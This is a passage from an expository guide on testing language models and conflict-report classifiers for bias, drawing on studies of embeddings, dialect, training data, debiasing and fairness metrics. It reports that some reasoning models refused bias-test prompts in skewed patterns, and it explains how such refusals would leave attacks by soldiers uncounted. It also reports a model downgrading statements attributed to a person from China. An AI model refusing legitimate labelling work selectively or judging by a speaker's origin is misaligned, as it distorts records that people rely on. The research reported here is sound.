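Fine-tuning every candidate model takes time, so researchers have looked for quicker tests. For the best-known one, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan adapted the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test, to embeddings in 2017. In the original test, people sort words as fast as they can, and most are quicker when a pairing matches a common association, such as flowers with pleasant words.

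The version for embeddings replaces reaction time with the cosine of the angle between two words' lists of numbers, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It needs two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. For each target word w,

s(w) = (average cosine of w with the words in A) − (average cosine of w with the words in B)

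and the size of the effect is

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

The monitoring group might put "soldiers" and "troops" in X, "rebels" and "insurgents" in Y, "protect" and "restore" in A, and "attack" and "kill" in B. If the four values of s are 0.10, 0.06, −0.02 and −0.06, the averages for X and Y differ by 0.12, the standard deviation is 0.063, and d is 1.9 out of a maximum of 2. So d can be nearly as large as possible even when the cosines differ very little, because it measures the gap between the two sets relative to the spread of the values.

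Four target words, two in each set, are too few to tell whether a result is due to chance. To check this, the tester shuffles the target words between X and Y and counts how often a random split gives a d at least as large as the original. Four words allow only six splits, so even a perfect separation would occur by chance one time in six. Eight words in each set allow 12,870 splits.

In word embeddings from web text, Caliskan and colleagues reproduced every human association they tried, including that of men with careers and women with family (effect size d = 1.81). They also found that the more women worked in an occupation in the United States, the closer its name was to female words. An association can therefore reflect a fact, a prejudice or both, and d does not distinguish between them. If rebels attacked civilians more often in the pretraining period, "rebels" will be closer to "attack"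 for that reason, but the classifier may still misjudge a different war.

Companies that sell access to a language model usually keep its embeddings private. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that doesn't need them, in which the tester gives the model names and other words to pair. GPT-4 often paired Julia with "home", "parent" and "wedding", and Ben with "office", "management" and "salary", although its makers had trained it to avoid expressing bias openly.

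Such pairings matter only if they predict what a model does in real tasks, and the evidence for that is mixed. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, tested ten models and found biased associations in all of them, strongest for race and socioeconomic status. Models with stronger associations made significantly more discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks. But Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, cite earlier comparisons that found only a limited correlation between such internal bias scores and bias in practical tasks. The monitoring group can reasonably treat a high d as a reason to look further, but a low d doesn't guarantee that a model will be unbiased in practice.

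### Disguised cues

Post-training, which follows pretraining, teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. This makes direct questions about social groups less informative. A tester can instead give the model text that suggests a group without naming it. In a study published in *Nature* in 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models tweets in African American English and versions of them in standard American English, and asked what the writers were like. They called the method matched guise probing, after experiments from the 1960s in which people rated recordings of one speaker using different accents.

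When Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans by name, the more recent models mostly chose favourable adjectives. The same models chose words such as "lazy" and "stupid" when only the dialect revealed the writer's background. In invented murder trials where the only information about the defendant was a tweet, the models chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in standard English. Training on human feedback had weakened the open stereotypes but not the hidden ones, so a model could pass a test that named the group and still do badly on one that used only dialect.

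Hofmann's comparison leaves open whether the models react to race or to the low prestige of a dialect. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports on a study by Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji that added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to the two American varieties. These two come from the same country but differ in prestige. They wrote 260 sets of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in all four varieties, and had ten open models judge the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. Abdullah and Orji found that models can attach different stereotypes to different dialects. Orji argues that only the dialect can explain a difference, because the versions mean the same. But the versions may also differ in formality, so a tester should add an informal text in standard English as a control.

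A group that reads reports from Nigeria can take eyewitness accounts in Pidgin, have a speaker of both varieties rewrite each one in standard English, and ask the model how credible the witness is in each version. If the model rates the standard English versions as more credible, a classifier built on it may discount attacks that villagers describe in Pidgin.

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) looked inside the models for the source of such differences. An embedding model gave tweets in African American English and their rewrites in standard English an average similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated documents, so it largely captured their shared meaning. But in nine language models, a linear classifier identified a question's dialect at least 99% of the time from the model's internal activations at the point where it answered.

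If a pretrained model's features encode dialect, the second factor in Isley and colleagues' formula, how far the features reveal the group, is close to its maximum. This is not a bias in itself, but if coders are even slightly less willing to believe accounts in one dialect, the model can learn that pattern during fine-tuning.

Yang also found that models from every family tested, including GPT-5.5, reasoned less accurately when a problem was in African American English. One possible cause was the tokeniser, which splits text into the pieces (tokens) that a model reads. It tends to split "buildin'" into several tokens but keep "building" whole. When Yang made nine models read single characters instead, the accuracy gap narrowed in four and widened in five, so at least part of the cause is in the models' parameters.

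Yang also compared gradients, the changes to a model's parameters that a text would cause in training. Two versions of the same problem in different dialects produced less similar gradients than two unrelated texts in standard English. The monitoring group should therefore not assume that a labelled report in standard English will teach the model much about the same kind of event in dialect. However, Yang measured gradients for predicting text, and those for fine-tuning a classifier may behave differently.

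Post-training could in principle correct these differences or add to them. It often relies on a reward model, which scores possible answers so that the language model can learn to produce high-scoring ones. *Rejected Dialects*, by Mire, Aysola and colleagues, introduced tests for bias against African American English in reward models. Yang found that reward models scored the dialect inconsistently. They gave words used only in the dialect higher scores than words used only in standard English, but the same models penalised the dialect in some tasks and not in others when scoring whole pieces of reasoning.

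In a test of disinformation detection, a task close to the monitoring group's own, dialect reduced accuracy modestly on average. *DIA-HARM* (2026) used grammatical rules to convert texts from standard disinformation collections into 50 varieties of English, including African and Caribbean ones, and tested 16 detectors on them. On human-written texts, dialect lowered the F1 score by 1.4% to 3.6%. But some models lost more than 33% on collections that mixed human and machine-written content, so the average doesn't reliably predict how any one model will perform. Dialect generated by rules is also more regular than dialect written by people, so the real losses may be larger.

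### Correct answers that take a model longer

Some differences do not show in the answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) used the length of these steps much as psychologists use reaction time. They gave each model lists of words and an instruction, such as to sort men under "career" and women under "family", then asked where "Steve" belonged. In half the trials they reversed the instruction. The correct answer follows from the instruction either way, so a model without learned associations should need about the same number of tokens for both.

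OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more reasoning tokens on average when the instruction went against the usual association, and showed the effect in nine of ten tests. DeepSeek-R1 showed a smaller effect in eight. In the tests on race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used more tokens when the instruction matched the stereotype. Its reasoning discussed the test's relevance to bias far more often than the other models' did, but Lee and Lai found that this did not explain the difference in token use.

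The models also used more tokens to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, so the test seems to measure how common a pairing is in the training text. Its figures should not be read as a measure of prejudice. Lee and Lai also did not establish that longer reasoning leads to more errors. The monitoring group could still count the tokens its own model uses to reason about each report. If reports of attacks by the army need longer reasoning than matched reports about rebels, the group should check the unclear army cases by hand.

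The refusals in this study point to a more direct danger. Lee and Lai left them out of the main comparison, but 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the instruction went against the stereotype, while 84% of Claude's came when it agreed with the stereotype. In a monitoring system, a refusal leaves a report unlabeled. If a model refuses more often when soldiers are the killers, the system will undercount those attacks, and the missing ones won't be recorded as errors.

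Researchers disagree about whether reasoning reduces biased associations. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports reductions of up to 91% in some settings, though the effect varied with the type of model and bias. Jia and colleagues found no significant reduction across their ten models. Both results can be right if reasoning helps only certain models, so a group that relies on reasoning should run its tests with and without it.

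### When a model acquires its biases

To find out when these associations form, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints from open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters.

They relied mainly on two collections of sentence pairs, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. In each pair, one sentence expresses a stereotype, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people", and the other contradicts it, in this case by replacing "lazy" with "diligent". The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after adjusting for length. A model that scores above 50% counts as stereotyped.

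OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, scored 46% on CrowS-Pairs before any training. Its score rose to 58% in the first 130,000 steps (6.8% of pretraining) and to only 60% in the remaining 1.8 million. Most of its early progress in predicting the last word of a passage came in the same period, but this ability kept improving after the bias score levelled off. Trhlik and colleagues saw the same early rise in a much smaller model.

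Yahia and colleagues suspect that a model learns stereotypes the way it learns the rest of language, from which words occur together. To test this, they went back to samples of the pretraining text and calculated, for each pair of sentences,

ΔPMI = PMI(Italy, lazy) − PMI(Italy, diligent)

where PMI is the pointwise mutual information defined earlier. They counted two words as occurring together if they were within 40 words of each other. Pairs with a higher ΔPMI tended to have a stronger stereotyped preference in the model, even after adjustment for word frequency and sentence length. The correlation was absent before training, significant from step 2,000 onwards, and present in both OLMo and another model, Pythia 1B. It continued through post-training.

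A correlation doesn't prove that these word pairs caused the preference, since a corpus in which "Italy" often occurs near "lazy" probably contains the stereotype in other wordings too. Comparing models trained on different texts is a stronger test, but the researchers first had to know how much scores vary by chance. They tested ten versions of Pythia 410M that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. Overall scores varied by up to 3.9 percentage points on CrowS-Pairs and 2.9 on StereoSet. For stereotypes about physical appearance, the range was 19.4 points, from 46% to 65%, but that category has only 72 pairs, so the difference amounts to 14 pairs.

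Next they compared 25 models of a billion parameters, each trained on a different recipe of pretraining data. Five of the recipes blend two large text collections, Dolma1.7 and DCLM-Baseline, in different proportions:

| Share of DCLM-Baseline | CrowS-Pairs score | StereoSet score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.17% | 60.97% |
| 25% | 57.66% | 61.82% |
| 50% | 58.56% | 61.40% |
| 75% | 58.62% | 63.49% |
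| 100% | 59.15% | 61.92% |

The StereoSet score rises, falls, rises and falls again, and Yahia and colleagues conclude that the effects of mixing data do not follow the proportions used. The evidence for this is weak because there is only one model per recipe, each score has a margin of about two points either way, and the five scores span 2.5 points, less than the spread across the ten seeds in the smaller model. The CrowS-Pairs score, by contrast, rises at every step.

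Filtering had inconsistent effects too. Keeping only the tenth of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.9 for another. Removing Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. The largest change came from keeping the 3% of DCLM-Baseline that a classifier rated most educational, which lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 59% to 52%, well beyond the margins of error, but lowered the StereoSet score by only two points. A builder who knows only that a model's training data was cleaned therefore knows little about how the cleaning affected any particular bias.

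### What post-training leaves in place

Post-training barely changed the overall result. OLMo 2 1B scored 59.8% on CrowS-Pairs just before it and 59.7% after. Yahia and colleagues wanted to know whether the mechanism behind the score had changed, so they traced it in three steps, using models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from three families:

1. They ran the model normally and measured how much it preferred the stereotyped sentence.
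2. They added random noise to the embedding of the word for the group, such as "Italy", and measured the preference again.
3. They repeated the noisy run but restored the original internal numbers at one word and one layer, to see how much of the preference came back.

The share that comes back is

(restored − noisy) / (normal − noisy)

In OLMo, the preference for gender stereotypes was 0.241 in the normal run and 0.145 in the noisy one. Restoring the numbers for the group word at the first layer recovered 70% of the difference before post-training and 69% after it, and the pattern across layers was similar in all three families. Inserting the numbers from the model before post-training into the model after it, or the reverse, had nearly the same effect.

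The strength of the preference changed by clearly more than chance in only three of nine comparisons (three model families, each tested on three types of stereotype), and in all three it increased, by 8% to 14%. Post-training can make a model's answers more acceptable while the preference from pretraining remains, which fits what Hofmann and colleagues found with dialect.

These models were small, with at most 13 billion parameters, because the researchers lacked the computing power for larger ones. The leading commercial models are much larger and get far more post-training, so the result may not hold for them. It applies more directly to the small open models that many groups fine-tune.

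The benchmarks are a bigger problem. Before it had been trained on any text, OLMo preferred the stereotyped sentence in only 21% of CrowS-Pairs' religion pairs. Something other than stereotypes, perhaps the length of the words, must affect the score, so 50% is not a true neutral point. Training raised the religion score by 22 points to 43%, even though a score below 50% looks like a bias against the stereotypes. Something other than stereotypes may also affect the tracing results. Noise on the group word removed only 40% of OLMo's gender preference, and part of the rest may exist only because one adjective is more common than the other. Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues also reported in 2021 that many pairs in both collections were unclear or expressed no real stereotype. Yahia and colleagues used a revised CrowS-Pairs that corrects some of these faults.

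A third benchmark, BBQ, asks multiple-choice questions instead and could make a biased model look neutral. The smaller OLMo models tended to pick the same answer letter whatever the question. Because BBQ spreads the stereotyped answers evenly over the letters, this pushes the bias score towards zero. Users of such a test should shuffle the answers and check how often the model picks each letter.

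### Removing a bias after pretraining

If a builder can locate a bias in the embeddings, it seems natural to subtract it. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed this in 2016. They took the difference between the embeddings of pairs such as "she" and "he", and combined ten such differences into a single gender direction g with length 1. For every word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", they replaced the embedding v with

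v′ = v − (v · g) g

which removes the part of v that lies along g, and rescaled the result. A neutral word is then no closer to "she" than to "he" along that direction. They also had the system complete analogies of the form "he is to doctor as she is to" something. Crowd workers judged 19% of the original analogies to be stereotyped, and 6% after the correction.

In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that most of the gender bias remained in the corrected embeddings. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and other words with the same stereotype. They took the 500 words most biased towards men in the original embeddings and the 500 most biased towards women, and had a program sort the corrected embeddings into two clusters without using any information about gender. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words. A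 classifier trained on some of the corrected embeddings also predicted the original bias of the others about 89% of the time.

A classifier for conflict reports could use the same kind of leftover information, much as it uses proxies when someone deletes the actor's name. Removing the direction that runs from "rebels" to "soldiers" would still leave "barracks" and "checkpoint" close together.

Later methods try to remove everything that reveals group membership. In 2020 Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the embeddings, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats the process on what remains until a new classifier can't predict gender. In 2023 Nora Belrose and colleagues found a way to do this in one step with the smallest possible change to the embeddings. They proved that a linear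 model can learn nothing about group membership from a set of features exactly when the average features are the same for every group.

That guarantee covers only linear models. Suppose one number in the corrected embedding is always 0 for rebel reports, and is −1 for half of the state reports and 1 for the other half. The average is 0 for both groups, so a logistic regression would give the number a weight of zero. But the neural networks that most builders fine-tune can learn the rule "anything except 0 means state forces", which identifies the actor every time. Trhlik and colleagues note that nonlinear tests often find bias left over after these corrections.

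Even when erasure works, it can remove information that the task needs. The monitoring group has to record who carried out each attack, and for that it can't use a model that no longer distinguishes soldiers from rebels. At most, it could use the erased version in the classifier that decides whether an attack took place, and another model to identify the attacker.

Few researchers have tried the alternative, changing the text before pretraining, because it means training a new model each time. Trhlik and colleagues estimate that training a model like BERT takes over 500 hours on a graphics processor. They reduced this to about 30 hours by using a BabyLM, a compact model trained on roughly as many words as a child hears by the age of 13.

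One study first checked that a small model, a BabyLM, was a fair substitute for BERT. It applied six ways of reducing bias during or after training to both models and compared the changes in bias and language ability. The two models responded very similarly, with a correlation of 0.98. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) lowered the overall bias score when aimed at gender, but when aimed at race it did not, and it made the models less accurate.

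The researchers then added to the pretraining text a gender-reversed copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, which made the text 59% longer. The new model learned some of the language more slowly but nearly caught up with longer training, and its bias did not grow steadily as the original model's had. When the researchers instead added the same number of random duplicate sentences, the model lost as much ability but its bias fell only slightly. The benefit must have come mostly from the balance between men and women in the text.

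This helps explain why Yahia and colleagues' 25 recipes had small effects. The recipes changed which websites and books a model was trained on, but most large collections of text probably contain the same stereotypes. Reversing the gender in individual sentences changes the co-occurrences directly. However, Trhlik and colleagues did not retrain BERT on the balanced text, and they measured bias with the same two flawed benchmarks. Political slant is also harder to reverse than a pronoun like "he". Swapping the army and the rebels in every news story would fill the training text with events that never happened.

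The monitoring group can't afford to pretrain a large model, but it can choose among existing ones. It can copy Feng and colleagues' design by fine-tuning several candidates on the same labelled reports and comparing their errors for each actor, region and dialect. It should fine-tune each candidate several times with different random seeds, because a difference between two models means little if runs of the same model differ as much.

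## Testing the finished classifier

A classifier that does well overall can still do badly on the cases that matter most. If rebels carry out three-quarters of the attacks on civilians and the army carries out the rest, a classifier that finds 95% of rebel attacks and 75% of army attacks will find 90% of all attacks. The monitoring group could truthfully report the 90% figure, but its table of attacks by actor would still understate the army's share.

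The group therefore needs a miss rate and a false alarm rate for every category its readers will compare. If it publishes totals by actor and by region, it should test each actor, each region and combinations such as army attacks in the north. It should also list the framings its sources use, such as "clash", "massacre" or "terrorists neutralised", and note whether each report relies on an army spokesman or on residents. If the group decides on all these comparisons before the test, nobody can pick a flattering one afterwards.

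The test starts with a gold sample, a random sample of reports that people label with special care and the classifier has never seen. The group runs the classifier on the sample, calculates both error rates for each actor and region, and reports every difference with its margin of error. It then changes a single detail in some of the reports to see whether the classifier's output changes.

### How many cases the test needs

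Suppose the sample contains 100 real attacks by each side, and the classifier finds about 90% of them. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the two shares is

margin = 1.96 × √( h₁(1 − h₁)/n₁ + h₂(1 − h₂)/n₂ )

where h₁ and h₂ are the shares found and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of real attacks. Here the margin is 1.96 × √(0.0009 + 0.0009), or about 8 percentage points either way. If the classifier found 92 of the rebels' attacks and 86 of the army's, the group could not tell whether the difference was real. To narrow the margin to 2 points, it would need about 1,730 real attacks by each side.

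If 4% of all reports describe army attacks on civilians, the group has to label about 2,500 random reports to find even 100 that do. The group can find them faster by taking extra reports that the classifier scored highly. But most of the attacks the classifier missed will have low scores, so the group must also sample low-scoring reports and weight the results to match the full collection.

Testing many groups also turns up differences by chance. With two error rates in each of ten regions, about one of the 20 comparisons will fall outside its 95% margin even if the classifier treats every region alike. The testers should use a fresh sample to check any gap that stands out.

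Even a real gap may not come from bias, because one side's reports may be harder to classify. Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2025), in *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, tested language models on stance classification, the task of deciding whether a text supports or opposes something. The models' accuracy differed mainly between datasets and was lower when the target of a statement was ambiguous. If reports about rebels more often leave the victims unidentified, a classifier may make more errors on those reports regardless of what it has learned about rebels.

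### A test on events from Nigeria and Cameroon

Muki and Owolabi sampled 1,000 events from each country from ACLED's records for 2020 to 2024, half involving state forces and half involving other armed actors. They tested four small open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and two models that they had adapted by fine-tuning on 81,104 of ACLED's African events. Each model had to put every event into one of ACLED's six types. These are the results for Cameroon:

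| Model | Overall accuracy | Battles marked as attacks on civilians (of 339) | Attacks on civilians marked as battles (of 362) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.8% | 62 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.8% | 35 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.9% | 16 | 6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 66.2% | 14 | 6 |
| AfroConfliBERT (adapted) | 94.3% | 2 | 1 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA (adapted) | 96.4% | 1 | 3 |

Gemma misclassified 18.29% of the battles as attacks on civilians and never misclassified an attack on civilians as a battle. The adapted models made few errors in either direction. For Nigeria, Gemma misclassified 11.25% of the battles as attacks on civilians, and the adapted models were about 97% accurate overall.

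The instructions to the open models named the six categories but didn't define them, so only the adapted models could learn rules such as ACLED's treatment of crossfire deaths. Adding examples to the instructions had erratic effects. With three examples per category, Gemma's share of misclassified battles fell to 6.5%, but with five it rose to 10.0%. OLMo's share was 4.1% with no examples, 3.2% with three per category, and 11.2% with five.

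Using only a model's most confident answers raised accuracy but left many events for people to classify. For Mistral to exceed 80% accuracy in Cameroon, that share would have been about 47%.

Muki and Owolabi tested only small models, which they chose for their speed and low cost, so their figures don't show how frontier models would do. The texts were ACLED's own short summaries of each event. News reports are longer and less orderly, and a classifier may do worse on them.

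### Gaps in selection and gaps in error

The study also compares how the models treated state forces and other armed actors. The table shows the Nigerian results for violence against civilians. Each number is the figure for state forces minus the figure for other armed actors, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a gap in error rates that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

| Model | Share marked as attacks | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
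|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | −18.2 | +1.2 | +2.6 |
| Llama | −36.4 | 0.0 | −17.7* |
| Mistral | −32.3 | +22.5* | −5.3* |
| OLMo | −32.7 | +12.5* | −7.3* |
| AfroConfliBERT | −30.7 | +4.0 | −0.6 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | −31.7 | +6.6* | −0.8 |

The gap in the share marked, or selection gap, is large for every model. Muki and Owolabi treat it as a bias that adaptation failed to remove, and say it occurs "in identical tactical contexts". But the gap is between all events involving state forces and all events involving other actors, regardless of what happened in them. If state forces mostly fought battles and made arrests while militias mostly raided villages, even a perfect classifier would show a large selection gap.

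The adapted models' accuracy shows that most of their gap was already in ACLED's labels. AfroConfliLLAMA got about 30 of the 1,000 Nigerian events wrong. With 500 events on each side, each error could widen the gap by at most 0.2 points, so all 30 could account for at most 6 of its 31.7 points. ACLED's labels must therefore differ between the two sides by at least 25 points. That difference may reflect what the actors did or how reporters and coders described it, and we can't separate the two using the selection gap.

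The gaps in error rates are better evidence of bias in the models, because they compare events with the same ACLED label. Mistral's miss rate was 22.5 percentage points higher for attacks by state forces. Llama found attacks by state forces and by other actors at the same rate, but its false alarm rate was 17.7 percentage points higher for the other actors, so it would exaggerate their violence. Both errors make the state look better, but they would need different corrections.

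The adapted models had smaller gaps, but their error rates still differed between the two sides. In Nigeria, AfroConfliLLAMA missed more of the state's attacks. In Cameroon, AfroConfliBERT's false alarm rate was 8.4 points higher for state forces, a bias in the other direction. With 24 such comparisons in the study, about one should look significant by chance. AfroConfliLLAMA's 6.6-point gap could be that one, but Mistral's 22.5-point gap is almost certainly not due to chance. Since the results differ between two neighbouring countries, a group that covers several countries should test its classifier in each.

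### Changing one detail at a time

A counterfactual test changes one detail of a text, such as who acted, and checks whether the classifier's output changes. Because the rest of the text stays the same, a change in output can't be due to one text being harder to classify than the other.

Suppose the group takes 200 reports and writes a second version of each with soldiers and rebels swapped. In 24 pairs, the classifier marks an attack only when the rebels committed it, and in 6 pairs only when the soldiers did. The label changes in 30 pairs, or 15%, but the bias against rebels is (24 − 6)/200, or 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. If the 30 changes had split evenly, the classifier would be unstable but would not favour either side.

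Muki and Owolabi used this method to test framing on events they had rated as unambiguous. The phrase "violating human rights" changed 66.7% of the labels in Cameroon, but that was four of six cases, probably a single event given to all six models, and the 95% interval runs from 22% to 96%. In the firmer Nigerian results, adding "unprovoked" changed 21.1% of 114 labels, and "using excessive force" changed 19.3%.

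They also made neutral edits that should not affect the label, such as replacing "said" with "stated" or "Monday" with "Tuesday". These changed 4.4% of the labels in Nigeria and 12.2% in Cameroon, so loaded phrases have to change labels more often than that to count as evidence of a reaction to framing. In Cameroon, Llama's label changed after 26.7% of the neutral edits and only 17.5% of the condemning ones. Without the neutral edits, a tester would have mistaken Llama's general instability for a reaction to framing.

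The open models varied a good deal in how often edits changed their labels. In Nigeria, condemning phrases changed 34.2% of OLMo's labels and 26.3% of Mistral's. No type of edit changed more than 7.9% of AfroConfliBERT's labels in Nigeria, or any of them in Cameroon. AfroConfliBERT may be stable because it often relies on punctuation. In 40% of the events that the researchers examined, a punctuation mark influenced its output more than any other part of the text.

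Asking the models for their reasons did not reliably reveal why a label had changed. When an edit changed Llama's label, its explanation nearly always changed too, but mentioned the edit in only 18% of cases. Mistral's explanations mentioned the edit in 8% of cases.

Some of the edits may have added facts as well as tone. If soldiers shot at protesters "in self-defense", the protesters may have been violent, and under ACLED's rules the event could then count as a riot rather than a protest. "Violating human rights" suggests that the victims were civilians. A careful human coder might also change the label after such edits. To test framing alone, the group should choose edits that don't change any fact the codebook's rules depend on, such as replacing "insurgents" with "terrorists".

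### Swapping names and speakers

In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) compared how party names affect human coders and models. They repeated a 2018 experiment by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, in which ten coders judged whether 200 statements from Austrian election manifestos were positive or negative about immigration. Each statement appeared with a randomly chosen party's name or with none. The coders judged statements to be more positive about immigration under the Greens' name and more negative under the far-right Freedom Party's. The two centrist parties' names made no difference.

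Vallejo Vera and Driggers then gave the statements to two ChatGPT models and two Llama models, attaching each party's name in turn. The Greens' name raised the chance of a positive label by 13.9 percentage points, and the Freedom Party's name raised the chance of a negative one by 17.2 percentage points. The centrist parties' names also affected the models. Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect.

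A name can be legitimate evidence. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example of a promise to "take care of the situation with the immigrants", which could be friendly or hostile depending on which party makes it. The monitoring group has to decide beforehand where the actor's identity may count. It matters for ACLED's distinction between an arrest and an abduction, but it shouldn't affect whether the classifier labels a dead farmer as a civilian.

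The effect of a name also depends on the subject. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers used statements on less divisive topics, the choice of party made no systematic difference. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found similar variation when they changed the supposed author of a text. They asked four models how much each agreed with 4,800 statements, and presented each statement in ten ways, including with no author, as written by "a person", and as written by "a person from China".

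All four models gave statements lower agreement scores when they were attributed to a person from China. The drop was largest for DeepSeek's model, at 6 points overall and 24 points for statements on politics and international relations. That model gave one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its written explanation was that someone from China would be expected to support Beijing's position. But for statements on the war in Gaza, the Chinese attribution raised its scores slightly. The monitoring group should therefore swap speakers as well as actors, for example by attributing the same account to residents and then to an army spokesman. It should repeat the test for each conflict it covers.

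Some swaps produce texts that make no sense. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), a study of how models read posts by Spanish party leaders, replaced the names in the posts with placeholders and varied only the stated author. Even so, a keyword check found 46% of the posts implausible under at least one of the three names, since only the prime minister would speak for the government. The study reports results for plausible and implausible attributions separately. The monitoring group should do the same, because a report that rebels without aircraft bombed a village may change the classifier's output simply by being strange.

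### Audits of ready-made tools

Many organisations use text-analysis tools that someone else built, and outsiders can test these with the same methods. *Automated Ableism* by Narayanan Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), an early audit for disability bias, covered four tools that score how positive or negative a text is and two models that score toxicity. Google's was the only commercial cloud service, and the rest were free libraries or open models.

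The researchers wrote ten sentence templates, such as "I have a … friend", and filled the gap with disability terms, terms for people without disabilities, or common adjectives. All six tools gave significantly worse scores to sentences with at least some of the disability terms. TextBlob, a free library, scored "My neighbour is a tall person" at 0 and the same sentence about a blind person at −0.5.

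The causes probably differed between tools. Clinical terms such as "hearing loss" lowered the average score from VADER, another free tool, by 0.25. VADER uses a fixed word list and hand-written rules, so its bias probably comes from negative entries for words like "loss", not from training data. The evidence against Google's service was weaker. In the templates, clinical terms lowered its score by 0.04, while common adjectives such as "great" and "big" lowered it by 0.05. The difference was clearer in sentences from Twitter and Reddit, where average scores were −0.09 for clinical terms and −0.03 for common adjectives.

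The closest thing to a retest is *Lost in Moderation* by Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), an audit of five commercial hate speech detection services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. In 2024 the researchers sent the services more than five million queries and measured how often each one scored a hateful text higher than a harmless one. Half the texts in each collection concerned a particular group. For disability, in a partly machine-written collection, OpenAI's service scored the hateful text higher 93% of the time and Google's 41%, where guessing would give 50%. Google's false alarm rate reached 99% in the tests on texts about Jewish and disabled people. Most of the services also missed much of the hate speech against disabled people.

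Hartmann and colleagues also ran a counterfactual test and found that terms for most minorities raised the hate-speech scores. The test was inconclusive for disability because the templates contained no disability terms and the real sentences contained very few. The audit therefore shows that services still made unequal errors on texts about disability in 2024, but not whether the terms themselves caused those errors.

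*AccessEval* (2025) tested 21 language models on pairs of questions in which only one mentioned a disability. Answers to the questions that mentioned a disability contained more factual errors and stereotypes, and their tone was more negative. In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) found that four models could recognise language about autism but often missed that a text was offensive. The models tended to rely on keywords, while human annotators considered the context and the speaker. A classifier can therefore be too sensitive to particular words and still miss harmful text.

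### When fairness criteria conflict

It seems natural to require that a fair classifier have the same miss rate, the same false alarm rate and the same precision for every group. Precision is the share of the items it marks that really belong to the category. But if prevalence differs between groups, an imperfect classifier can't meet all three requirements. Suppose attacks on civilians make up 40% of the reports on the army and 20% of the reports on the rebels:

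| | Army | Rebels |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real attacks | 400 | 200 |
| Attacks found | 320 | 160 |
| False alarms | 80 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| False alarm rate | 13.3% | 5% |

The false alarm rates differ because 80 is a larger share of the army's 600 other reports than 40 is of the rebels' 800. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula:

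f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here f is the false alarm rate, p the prevalence, v the precision and m the miss rate. If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different prevalence, their false alarm rates must differ.

The formula helped explain a dispute about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so if the ratings were equally precise for both groups, the error rates could not all be equal.

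Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for calibrated probabilities. Calibration is compatible with equality in one error rate, but *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that achieving both is no better than randomising some of an existing classifier's predictions. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) illustrates the problem with an example about detention before trial. Making the risk scores for Black defendants barely better than random would equalise the false alarm rates, but courts would then detain people largely by chance instead of detaining the most dangerous.

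False alarm rates also depend on which harmless items are in the test. If the group added 800 reports of rebels playing football, and the classifier correctly left them all unmarked, the rebels' false alarm rate would halve to 2.5%, even though the classifier would be no better at judging reports of violence. The group should therefore calculate the rate on reports that could plausibly describe an attack.

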